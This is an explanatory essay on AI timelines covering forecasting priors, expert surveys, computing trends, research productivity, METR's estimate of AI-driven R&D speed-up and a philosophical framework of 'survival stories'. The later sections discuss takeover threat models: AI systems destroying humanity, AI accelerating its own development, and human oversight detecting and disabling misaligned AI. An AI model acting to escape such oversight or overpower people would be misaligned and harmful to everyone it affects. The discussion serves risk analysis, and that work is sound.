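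The overall hit rate is rather uncertain, but predictions about computing did better than those about other fields in all three formal reviews. In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser's impression from reading many old predictions is that educated opinion usually underestimates what will become feasible, while futurists judge feasibility better but expect things too soon. Fye and colleagues found that errors ran equally in both directions, which doesn't support the claim that futurists expect things too soon, though their sample went well beyond famous futurists.

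### Davidson's estimate

These reviews cover many kinds of invention. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to use the record of ambitious research to estimate the chance of just one, AGI. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year only how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has built AGI yet. He asks what that person should have expected in 2021.

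He starts with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace invented to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose that each year of research has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

1/(*n* + 2).

The result is the same as if there had been two imaginary years before the real ones, one a success and one a failure. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 was

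65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

or about 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thinks this is too high. Laplace's rule gives the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, even though people already knew that ambitious projects rarely work so quickly. The answer also depends on the unit of time. Counting months instead of years raises the chance of success within ten years to 99%.

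His remedy is to replace the initial 1/2 with a smaller number, 1/*N*. After *n* failures the chance for the next year is then 1/(*N* + *n*), and the chance of success at some point in the next *m* years is

*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

If *N* is 300, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. The estimate also depends on the start date. Davidson considers starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, and in 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols.

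| Year the count begins | Laplace's 1/2 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 4% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |

The start date matters a lot to an optimist but hardly at all to a pessimist, since someone who expected the work to take a thousand years learns little from 64 years of failure. Davidson concludes that anyone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have thought from the beginning that it would probably take centuries.

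The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on *N*, which he chooses by looking at reference classes. He thinks the most informative one is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out failures. Depending on how he adjusts for this omission, the first-year chance ranges from 1/3000 to 1/50, which puts the chance of AGI by 2036 between 0.5% and 12%. Inventions that transform work and society are so rare that he puts the first-year chance of AGI below 1/130. Well-known mathematical conjectures have had about a 1/170 chance of being settled each year. This class has the best data, but he considers it the least relevant.

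Davidson also measured effort by researchers' time and by computing power instead of by years. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would add an unusually large amount of effort compared with the total so far. His central estimate rose from 4% to 8% using researchers' time and to 15% using computing power. He combined the approaches, assigned an initial 10% probability to AGI being impossible to build, and estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

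A reader of Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* objected that the same method should apply to mind reading or greatly extended lifespans, which belong to similar reference classes. Davidson had partly allowed for this. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and we expect fewer than one to arrive every twenty years, the average chance for each must be below 1/200 a year. He used a looser limit of 1/100. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless because no single event was the "first trial" at AGI. Davidson replies to this kind of criticism that the trials are only a convenient way to describe uncertainty about how much total effort AGI will need.

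The 2021 estimate is now out of date. The person in isolation learns only whether AGI exists. If nobody counts the systems of 2026 as AGI, there have been six more years of failure, and with *N* at 300 the chance for the next year falls from 1/364 to 1/370. It falls even though AI went from writing unreliable paragraphs to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis in those six years. Davidson knew that he was leaving out evidence about how close researchers were. In 2021 he thought this made his short-term figures too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI, but today it makes them too low.

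### How experts moved their dates

Expert surveys take account of what AI can already do. In the largest series, researchers who have published at leading AI conferences estimate when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do all human work. Some respondents answer about every *task* and others about every *occupation*.

| Year of survey | Researchers who took part | Median date, every task | Median date, every occupation |
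|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart. The wording of the question affected the answers much more than the year's progress did, even though ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys. These dates are a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, but it is still informative that both were earlier in the 2023 survey than in the previous one.

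Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that scores members of the public on the accuracy of their predictions, moved further. In 2020 the median date for a "general AI" was about fifty years away, and by early 2025 it was around 2031. The question requires a single system that can pass a long Turing test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. A model such as Astra could do very well on the first three tasks and still not meet the requirements, because it can't physically assemble the car.

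By September 2026, the presidents and chief executives quoted at the start of this dispute said AGI had already arrived, while the latest median estimate in the table for automating every occupation was still 90 years away. The two claims use different definitions, so both could be right.

Individual milestones are a fairer test of whether experts predict advances too early or too late. In a 2016 survey, the median researcher expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for American and Canadian students, in about 2050. In December 2025 an AI system solved all 12 of that year's problems. The median researcher also expected AI to produce theorems good enough for top mathematics journals in about 2059, and it was doing so by 2026. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International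 Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from two companies reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

But the researchers of 2016 also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and no robot could do so by then. Recent experts have predicted progress far too late in mathematics and too early in at least some manual work. The AI pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s, by contrast, predicted nearly everything too early.

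In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a different method and reached one of the lowest estimates, 0.4%. They entered the paper in a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10 to 45%, under a strict definition that required it to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work and wide deployment. They listed ten events that must all happen, such as the arrival of cheap robots and the construction of enough chip factories, estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the results.

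The smallest number in the product is a 16% chance that running an AGI will cost less than $25 an hour. That figure depends on an estimate that the brain does 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 100,000 times the figure that Carlsmith thought was probably enough. Raising the 16% to 80% would raise the total to 2%. Even if every technical step succeeded, they give only a 38% chance of avoiding delays from regulation, caution, war, pandemic or depression. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they defend each figure and invite readers to substitute their own. Sanders worked at OpenAI at the time, and both men thought AGI was possible and likely in the long run.

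### Thirty-two problems in six months

Mathematics is now an unusually good place to test whether long resistance is a sign of a barrier, because it has lists of problems that people failed to solve for decades. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mentioned them, and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. At the rate Davidson used for conjectures, 1/170 a year, about 0.3 of the 100 would be resolved in six months.

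Almost a third of the problems on the list in May have since been solved, so a problem can stay open for forty years without being close to impossible. The results surprised mathematicians. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says he had thought one of the results OpenAI released in October, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction".

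The reactions also suggest why some of the problems had lasted so long. Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Nobody had tried it on those problems before. Something similar happened with the hundreds of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes how a website changed the status of 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier without the site's editor knowing.

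A problem can therefore stay open for forty years while only a few people spend a few months on it. Effort is a better measure than time, which is why Davidson counted researchers and computing. If the computing used to train AI grows fourfold every year, the latest year accounts for three quarters of all the computing ever used for it. Seventy years without human-level AI then represents much less failed effort than it seems, at least if computing was what was missing.

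The count is limited as evidence, though, because a problem can be resolved by showing that the goal is impossible. OpenAI settled the exponent of matrix multiplication by proving that it can't be 2, the hoped-for value, so in that case people had long failed to reach the goal because of a real barrier. Counterexamples, which show that a conjecture is false, made up a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

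Most problems also went unsolved. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's October release contained results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given its model, or 9%. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Each took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, so the company could try thousands and publish the successes. Nobody can yet tell whether the other 3,600 or so need only more effort or whether some have no proof at all.

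The 32 problems show that decades of failure are weak evidence of a barrier, but researchers may not reach a goal as loosely defined as human-level AI at the same speed.

### Flight, fusion or neither

Every estimate from history depends on which past cases count as similar, and people can choose the cases that give the answer they want. Comparing AGI with flight suggests sudden success after a long period of ridicule, while comparing it with fusion suggests another seventy years of unmet promises. Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about AGI are mostly disagreements about which comparison to use, and that they come more from different views of how technology develops than from different technical knowledge.

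Nature provided a working example of both flight and fusion, so the existence of brains can't settle which of the two AI will resemble. It is more useful to compare how quickly builders could learn from their mistakes. In 1901 the Wrights tested around 200 model wings in a wind tunnel they had made themselves, and the next year they made hundreds of glides. ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, has been a formal project since 2006, and its managers don't expect research to start before 2034. AI is much closer to flight in this respect. A large training run takes months, and researchers can try out an idea on a small model in days, although AI's costs are moving towards those of fusion.

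An incomplete version of human-level AI is worth more than an incomplete fusion reactor or airplane. A reactor that returns half the energy it uses produces no surplus to sell, so fusion had to rely mainly on government funding for most of its history. The Wrights paid for their gliders with profits from their bicycle shop. A model that can do half of a programmer's work earns money, which can help pay for the next model. This makes AI less likely to be short of funding for decades, as fusion was, although investors can still decide that the next model costs too much.

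Another possible reference class is computing, the field with the best record in the reviews. But Kahn and Wiener's correct forecasts about computing were mostly that machines would become cheaper and more widespread. They put "true" artificial intelligence on the less likely list, along with fusion, and forecasts of AI have a far worse history than forecasts of computers. So even within computing, we would still have to choose whether to group AGI with computers or with AI.

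The choice matters less if one divides the goal into parts. AI work on mathematics and programming now resembles the development of flight, because trials are fast and cheap, while a household robot has to practise in real time with parts that break. AGI, strictly defined, requires both kinds of ability, so its date depends on the one that takes longer to develop.

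## The pace of progress over the last century

Many people who expect every obstacle to AI to be overcome rely more on how much has changed since 1900 than on old predictions. In Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023), the economist Max Roser compares that period with the rest of human history. Our ancestors made stone tools 3.4 million years ago and took another 2.4 million years to control fire. Thousands of years separated agriculture, writing and the wheel, so most people grew old with the technologies of their childhood. But the Wright brothers first flew in 1903 and people landed on the Moon 66 years later, so many lived to see both. Roser concludes that he will probably see technologies in his lifetime that he can't imagine today.

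Several other measures changed about as dramatically within a lifetime or less.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth, United States | 47 years (1900) | 79 years (2024) |
| Life expectancy at birth, world | About 32 years (1900) | About 73 years (2023) |
| Electricity generated per person, United States | About 75 kilowatt-hours (1902) | About 12,700 kilowatt-hours (2024) |
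| Cost of a standard computation, after inflation | 190 billion times the later cost (1940s) | 1 (2000–2006) |
| Operations used to train a leading neural network | 5 × 10^17 (2012) | 5 × 10^26 (2025) |

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares clerks, mechanical calculators and computers on a single scale, where one unit is roughly the speed of a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers. Before the Second World War, the best machines were 10 to 100 times as fast as that person. By its estimates, the cost of computation began to fall much faster around 1944, halving about every 1.9 years until 1980 and about every 1.1 years after that. AI Impacts compared several such studies and found that they roughly agree on a tenfold improvement every five to six years since the 1940s.

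Epoch AI's database shows that the computing used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch AI's data also show that training AlexNet, the network that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012, took about a billionth of the computing that xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025.

Several of these trends have slowed or stopped. American life expectancy rose by 21 years between 1900 and 1950, largely because far fewer children died, but by only 11 years between 1950 and 2024. Americans generated hardly any more electricity in 2023 than in 2007. In September 1969, two months after the first Moon landing, a White House task group proposed sending people to Mars in the 1980s. Nobody has gone to Mars, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972.

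### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Ten years later he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years, which people now call Moore's law. If a chip starts with *N*₀ transistors, then after *t* years a new one should have

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/2).

Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. If that number had doubled every two years, a chip in 2021 would have had about 77 billion. Apple's M1 Max, released that year, had 57 billion. That is close for a fifty-year forecast, although Apple's chip was also about 35 times as large as Intel's.

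The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright had found a different pattern in 1936. Each time the total number of aeroplanes a factory had built doubled, the labour needed for the next one fell by about 20%. Wright's law generalises this to

*C*(*x*) = *C*₁ × *x*^(−*b*),

where *C*₁ is the cost of the first unit, *C*(*x*) is the cost of unit number *x*, and *b* is about 0.32 for a 20% fall. If the first aeroplane takes 100,000 hours of work, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the 1,024th about 10,700. To reduce the hours by the same proportion again, the factory would have to build more than a million. The price of solar panels has followed a similar curve since the 1970s, also falling by about 20% per doubling.

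When production grows exponentially, Wright's law and Moore's law predict the same cost curve, so it is hard to tell whether experience or time brings the cost down. In 2013 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested both laws on the histories of 62 technologies, using each to forecast later costs from only the data available at each date. Wright's law did best, and Moore's was close behind.

Researchers can only run such tests on technologies with long price records, though, and people tend to keep those records for products that succeed. American nuclear plants, by contrast, became more expensive as utilities built more of them. Improvement can also continue after one technology stops improving. Nordhaus's curve covers vacuum tubes, separate transistors and microprocessors, and costs were already falling fast before Moore made his forecast. But the curve also includes a slower period,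 beginning in the 1970s, that Nordhaus could not explain.

Both laws predict a quantity, such as the number of transistors on a chip, but not what people will be able to do with it. Someone in 1990 could have used Moore's law to predict the chips of 2022 fairly well, but not to predict that those chips would run chatbots. Forecasters have good reason to expect computing to become cheaper, but they need other evidence to link cheap computing to human-level AI.

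### The case that progress has slowed

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argues that daily life changed most between 1870 and 1970, when Americans got electric light, cars, running water and telephones. Since then, he thinks, the large improvements have mostly been in entertainment, communication and computing. A few years earlier, he had asked readers whether they would give up running water and indoor toilets to keep everything invented since 2002, and he expected them to say no.

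Gordon also uses total factor productivity, whose growth is the part of output growth that more labour and equipment don't explain. He calculates that it grew by 1.89% a year in the United States from 1920 to 1970, but by only 0.40% a year from 2004 to 2014. It would double in about 37 years at the first rate and about 173 years at the second.

One reply is that the statistics miss free services such as online maps. But the economist Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that the statistics would have to be missing about $2.7 trillion of American output a year, far more than most estimates of what those services are worth. A better reply is that new technology takes time to bring benefits. The economic historian Paul David pointed out that power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories got most of the benefit only in the 1920s, after reorganising their work around electric motors.

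Slower progress in computing is also an unlikely cause of the productivity slowdown. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation kept falling fast until its decline slowed in the mid-2010s, about a decade after productivity growth slowed. So computing can advance quickly while living standards hardly change. Intellectual advances can also have little economic effect; a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for instance, would add almost nothing to measured output. Gordon's evidence is therefore a reason to doubt that AI will make people richer soon, but a much weaker reason to doubt that researchers can build it.

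Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues made a more direct case in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as

growth rate ÷ research effort.

The number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year, doubling roughly every two years. But "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" finds that by 2014, keeping up that pace took about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate had fallen to an eighteenth of what it had been. The paper counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so an expensive machine counts as extra people. It also finds falling productivity in research on crops and medicine, and calculates that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

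Critics correctly point out that this measure makes later work look worse than it is. Doubling the transistor count of Intel's first processor meant adding 2,300 transistors, while doubling that of a chip like the M1 Max means adding 57 billion, so a modern engineer adds far more transistors than one in 1971 did. But for many purposes the proportional increase matters more. If each doubling of a chip's capacity improves what people can do with it by the same amount, then each improvement now takes about eighteen times as much effort.

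### Whether research has become less disruptive

A third argument for a slowdown comes from citations. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk studied 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents. They measured whether later researchers who cited a paper also cited the older work it had built on. If they didn't, the paper had presumably replaced that older work. Each paper's score is

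(*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*),

where *a* is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only its references. A paper with *a* = 6, *b* = 2 and *c* = 2 scores 0.4. The highest possible score is 1 and the lowest is −1. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field.

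Part of this fall may come from faulty records. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, *b* and *c* are zero, so the paper gets a perfect score as soon as anyone cites it. Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that such gaps are much more common for older papers, and that most of the decline disappears without them. Park and his colleagues replied that a decline remains after they correct for the gaps. Reference lists have also become longer, so a later paper is more likely to share a reference with the paper it cites, which lowers the score.

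The two sides still disagree about how much the average fell, but Park and his colleagues also reported that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed fairly stable. Since the total number published rose enormously, they now make up a much smaller share.

### Steady progress from growing effort

That result resembles Moore's law, which also held steady while the research behind it grew. The fast curves are compatible with the evidence of slowing because the curves measure output, whereas Bloom and his colleagues measure output per researcher. Progress can stay constant as long as effort grows fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

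Their figures show roughly what would happen if research effort stopped growing. Productivity fell eighteenfold over about 21 doublings of transistor counts, which means it halves about every five doublings. Suppose chip companies froze their research effort at a time when transistor counts were doubling every two years. After 14 years, a doubling would take about four years, and after 43 years, it would take about eight. Progress would slow gradually but not stop.

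Research effort that depends on people can't grow at its historical rate forever. Jones estimated in 2002 that about 80% of American growth between 1950 and 1993 came from longer schooling and from a larger share of people doing research. Neither can rise indefinitely, since people can't spend their whole lives at school and not everyone can be a researcher.

AI development depends even more on rising effort. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. If spending had stayed flat, the computing would have grown only about 1.4-fold a year. With all that growth, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since late 2024. It rose by six points a year before reasoning models arrived, so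 a change of method mattered too.

A freeze in spending would therefore slow AI much more abruptly than a freeze in research slows chips, unless developers found better methods faster. AI might help them do that, because a company with enough chips could run many copies of a trained model and so add research labour much faster than universities can train scientists. AI progress would then speed up if each improvement in the models added more useful research than it takes to find the next one. If it added less, progress would still be faster for a while, but AI's help wouldn't keep up as ideas got harder to find.

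### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best evidence so far on whether AI is already supplying this effort is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

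The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of progress in one. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

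Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make its later progress look like a larger speed-up than it was. Its models may also be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', and its earlier scores may have understated them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change in speed, but that unreleased internal models make this hard to believe.

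METR had other evidence, but Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up, so readers can't check it. METR also did not try the unreleased models itself, and its staff did not all agree on the twofold estimate. Tasks with clear answers are only part of a researcher's job, so Anthropic's work as a whole has not necessarily doubled in speed.

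**How much of the speed-up comes from AI** is less certain than the speed-up itself. METR guesses about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. But companies also use chips for experiments, which is a separate input. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), Karthik Tadepalli uses a model in which progress on AI software is proportional to

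*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour, including AI's, and *C* is the computing available for experiments. Doubling the labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. A company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy more computing for them, and Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, which makes his explanation plausible. Part of the disagreement is about what to count as AI's contribution, however. If Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was still an indirect cause.

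Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must have sped up much more than model progress did. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Suppose that half of past progress came from more training compute and half from better methods. To double the overall pace while compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the computing for experiments doesn't increase, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. She gives a range of four to nine times, and suggests ten for today because researchers have already found the easiest ideas. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which is close to her figure. But people are poor judges of their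 own productivity, and any extra computing for experiments would reduce the labour needed.

Cotra's calculation also gives a reason why the acceleration might fade. Human staff numbers grow at about the old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to keep progress at double speed. She thinks it may do far more than that, and that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. One company's benchmark scores over one year are too little evidence for an extrapolation as steep as Cotra's, but they are better evidence against the view that AI progress had begun to level off by October 2026.

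### From a fast century to a particular roadblock

A technology can progress rapidly overall and still run into limits that it doesn't overcome. In 1994 a fast Intel processor had a clock speed of 100 million cycles a second, and ten years later the fastest ran at 3.8 billion. Then heat became a serious problem, and after another twenty years the fastest desktop processors reached only about 6.2 billion, and only in short bursts. An engineer who had extrapolated the earlier trend would have badly overestimated clock speed. Computing still became much cheaper, because manufacturers put more processors on each chip and had them work in parallel.

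Airliners fly no faster today than the Boeing 707 did in 1958, though flying has become much cheaper and safer. Life expectancy has risen by decades, but the longest confirmed human life is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 aged 122. In both cases, people made progress on a broad goal while a narrower limit stayed in place, because researchers could choose whichever route worked.

Human-level AI is a broad goal because its definition doesn't require any particular kind of network or chip, which is a reason to doubt that the limits of any one method will stop it. But the stricter definitions require many abilities at once, and the pace of progress over the last century is much weaker evidence that developers will overcome every remaining limit by a given date.

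The last century better supports a more modest conclusion, that people are bad at guessing where limits lie. Around 1980, many engineers expected that printing circuits with light would stop working for features smaller than about a thousandth of a millimetre. Manufacturers now use light of much shorter wavelengths to print features dozens of times smaller. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But the planners who wanted people on Mars in the 1980s were too optimistic, so the record is a reason to be less certain both about when AI will improve and about whether it will stall.

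Measured limits deserve more trust than guesses. Engineers could foresee that clock speeds would stall because they could calculate how much heat a chip would produce, and that limit has largely held for two decades. Anyone who expects AI to stop at a particular point needs a similar calculation, and a reason why developers can't find another way to make progress, as chip makers did when clock speeds stalled.

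## What follows for someone who relies on AI stalling

A student who trains for work that AI might soon do is relying on AI to stall, and so is a government that puts off AI laws. The student needs the stall to last a whole career, perhaps forty years. Anyone who counts on a stall to protect humanity from dangerous AI needs it to last much longer.

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive AI over the next few thousand years. They start from an argument with two premises:

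1. AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful.
2. If they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

They use "extremely powerful" to mean able to threaten humanity's survival. Their definition of destruction includes near-extinction and a world where people can no longer make meaningful choices. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe four main ways that could happen.

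| Survival story | What saves humanity | False premise |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | 1 |
| Cultural plateau | People ban the research that would make it so | 1 |
| Alignment | AI's goals give it no reason to destroy humanity | 2 |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable AI that has such a goal | 2 |

A technical plateau is the most comfortable of the four, because nobody has to do anything to bring it about. Cappelen and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on it. AI could be dangerous without being cleverer than people, since millions of human-level systems running companies and weapons could come into conflict with people and win. So AI would have to stall before it could destroy humanity, either by itself or in the hands of terrorists. AI at roughly human level could also help improve AI, and each improvement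 might speed up the next.

They consider two replies, that larger language models will never learn to plan and that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. They answer that such problems may matter for decades but are unlikely to matter for millennia. That is a good answer for anyone worried about humanity's survival, but the student needs AI to stall for only forty years and could still take some comfort from the replies.

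Even a forty-year stall may be too much to expect from the limits of one method. Byrnes, in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), predicts that language models will never transform the world by themselves, but he takes little reassurance from this because he thinks ten or twenty years is enough time for researchers to invent and develop something else. In June 2026 he added that he regretted the word "plateau", because a method can keep improving at some tasks without ever acquiring certain other abilities. Chess engines, for example, get stronger with every version but no closer to taking over the world.

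### Combining the four stories

Cappelen and colleagues compare humanity's position to a game with four weighted coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity has to toss the second, and so on, and four tails mean destruction. The chance of destruction is therefore

(1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*),

where *t* is the chance of a technical plateau, *c* is the chance of a cultural plateau if there is no technical one, *a* is the chance of alignment if both plateaus fail, and *o* is the chance that oversight works if everything else has failed. They work out the result for several imaginary people.

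| Person | *t* | *c* | *a* | *o* | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They think that the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. They point out that someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must also give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance to keep the risk at or below 5%, because 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

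By the same arithmetic, if each of the other three stories has an even chance, the risk without a technical plateau is 12.5%. A 60% chance of a plateau reduces the risk to 5%, and a 92% chance reduces it to 1%. None of the arguments for an obstacle to AI comes close to justifying 92% confidence in a plateau that lasts thousands of years.

The percentages are illustrations, and no data support them. (One of the paper's comparisons is also wrong. It has the optimist rating survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that ratio applies to destruction. For survival the figures are 99.99% and 34%.)

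Dung, a philosopher at Bochum, objects that the list of survival stories may be incomplete. For instance, many superhuman AIs with conflicting aims might keep one another from taking over, even if people could neither align nor oversee them. Leaving out ways to survive makes the risk look too high, so he regards the resulting estimate as an upper bound. He would combine it with the older method of adding up the ways AI could cause a disaster, which gives a lower bound because it leaves out some disasters.

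In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle but doubt that they have overestimated by much. They compare themselves to a host who lists the reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, and probably thinks of most of them. But hosts can draw on the many times guests have failed to turn up, and nobody has any experience of extremely powerful AI. The result is also only an upper bound if the chances given to the four listed stories aren't too high.

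Grossi (2025) raises this worry in *What are the odds?*, arguing that the four layers of protection are connected. Aligned AI may be one of the best tools for overseeing AI. If half the possible methods of oversight depend on it, oversight has only a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed, and the moderate optimist's risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Grossi also considers adding unknown survival stories. One more story with an even chance of success halves the original 6.25% risk to 3.1%, and four more reduce it to 0.4%. The formula is sound, but people who assign even odds because they know nothing can get very different answers depending on how they divide up the possibilities.

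Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, makes the criticism that matters most to someone who relies on AI stalling. She borrows a distinction from Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) between a sudden disaster and a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society. Before a financial crisis, for instance, banks can run down their reserves for years without visible harm, until a shock they would once have survived brings them down. AI that had stopped improving could weaken institutions in a similar way as more of them came to depend on it.

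Cappelen and colleagues reply that if AI could cause extinction over hundreds of years, they would call it extremely powerful, so this would not be a technical plateau. Their definition covers her case, but it also makes a technical plateau harder to reach, because AI would have to stall at a level that stays safe after centuries of use in banks, armies and governments.

### When preparing is worth the cost

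Preparing for human-level AI can be worthwhile even if AI is unlikely to succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government can spend $20 billion on preparations such as safety research, inspections and retraining for workers. If AI stalls, the money is wasted. If AI doesn't stall, it does $1 trillion of damage to an unprepared country, and the preparations would prevent half of that. In this example, the expected benefit of preparing exceeds the cost if there is more than a 4% chance that AI doesn't stall.

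| Choice | Cost if AI stalls | Cost if AI doesn't stall |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | $20 billion | $520 billion |
| Don't prepare | Nothing | $1,000 billion |

If *p* is the chance that AI stalls, preparing is cheaper on average when

20 < (1 − *p*) × 500,

which means when *p* is below 96%. At 90%, preparing costs an average of $70 billion and not preparing costs $100 billion, so the government should prepare even though AI will probably stall. At 98% the averages are $30 billion and $20 billion, and it should save its money. This is the reasoning behind Russell's remark that betting against human ingenuity is no insurance.

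Confidence that AI will stall is only one reason to refuse, though. The result depends just as much on how well the preparations work.

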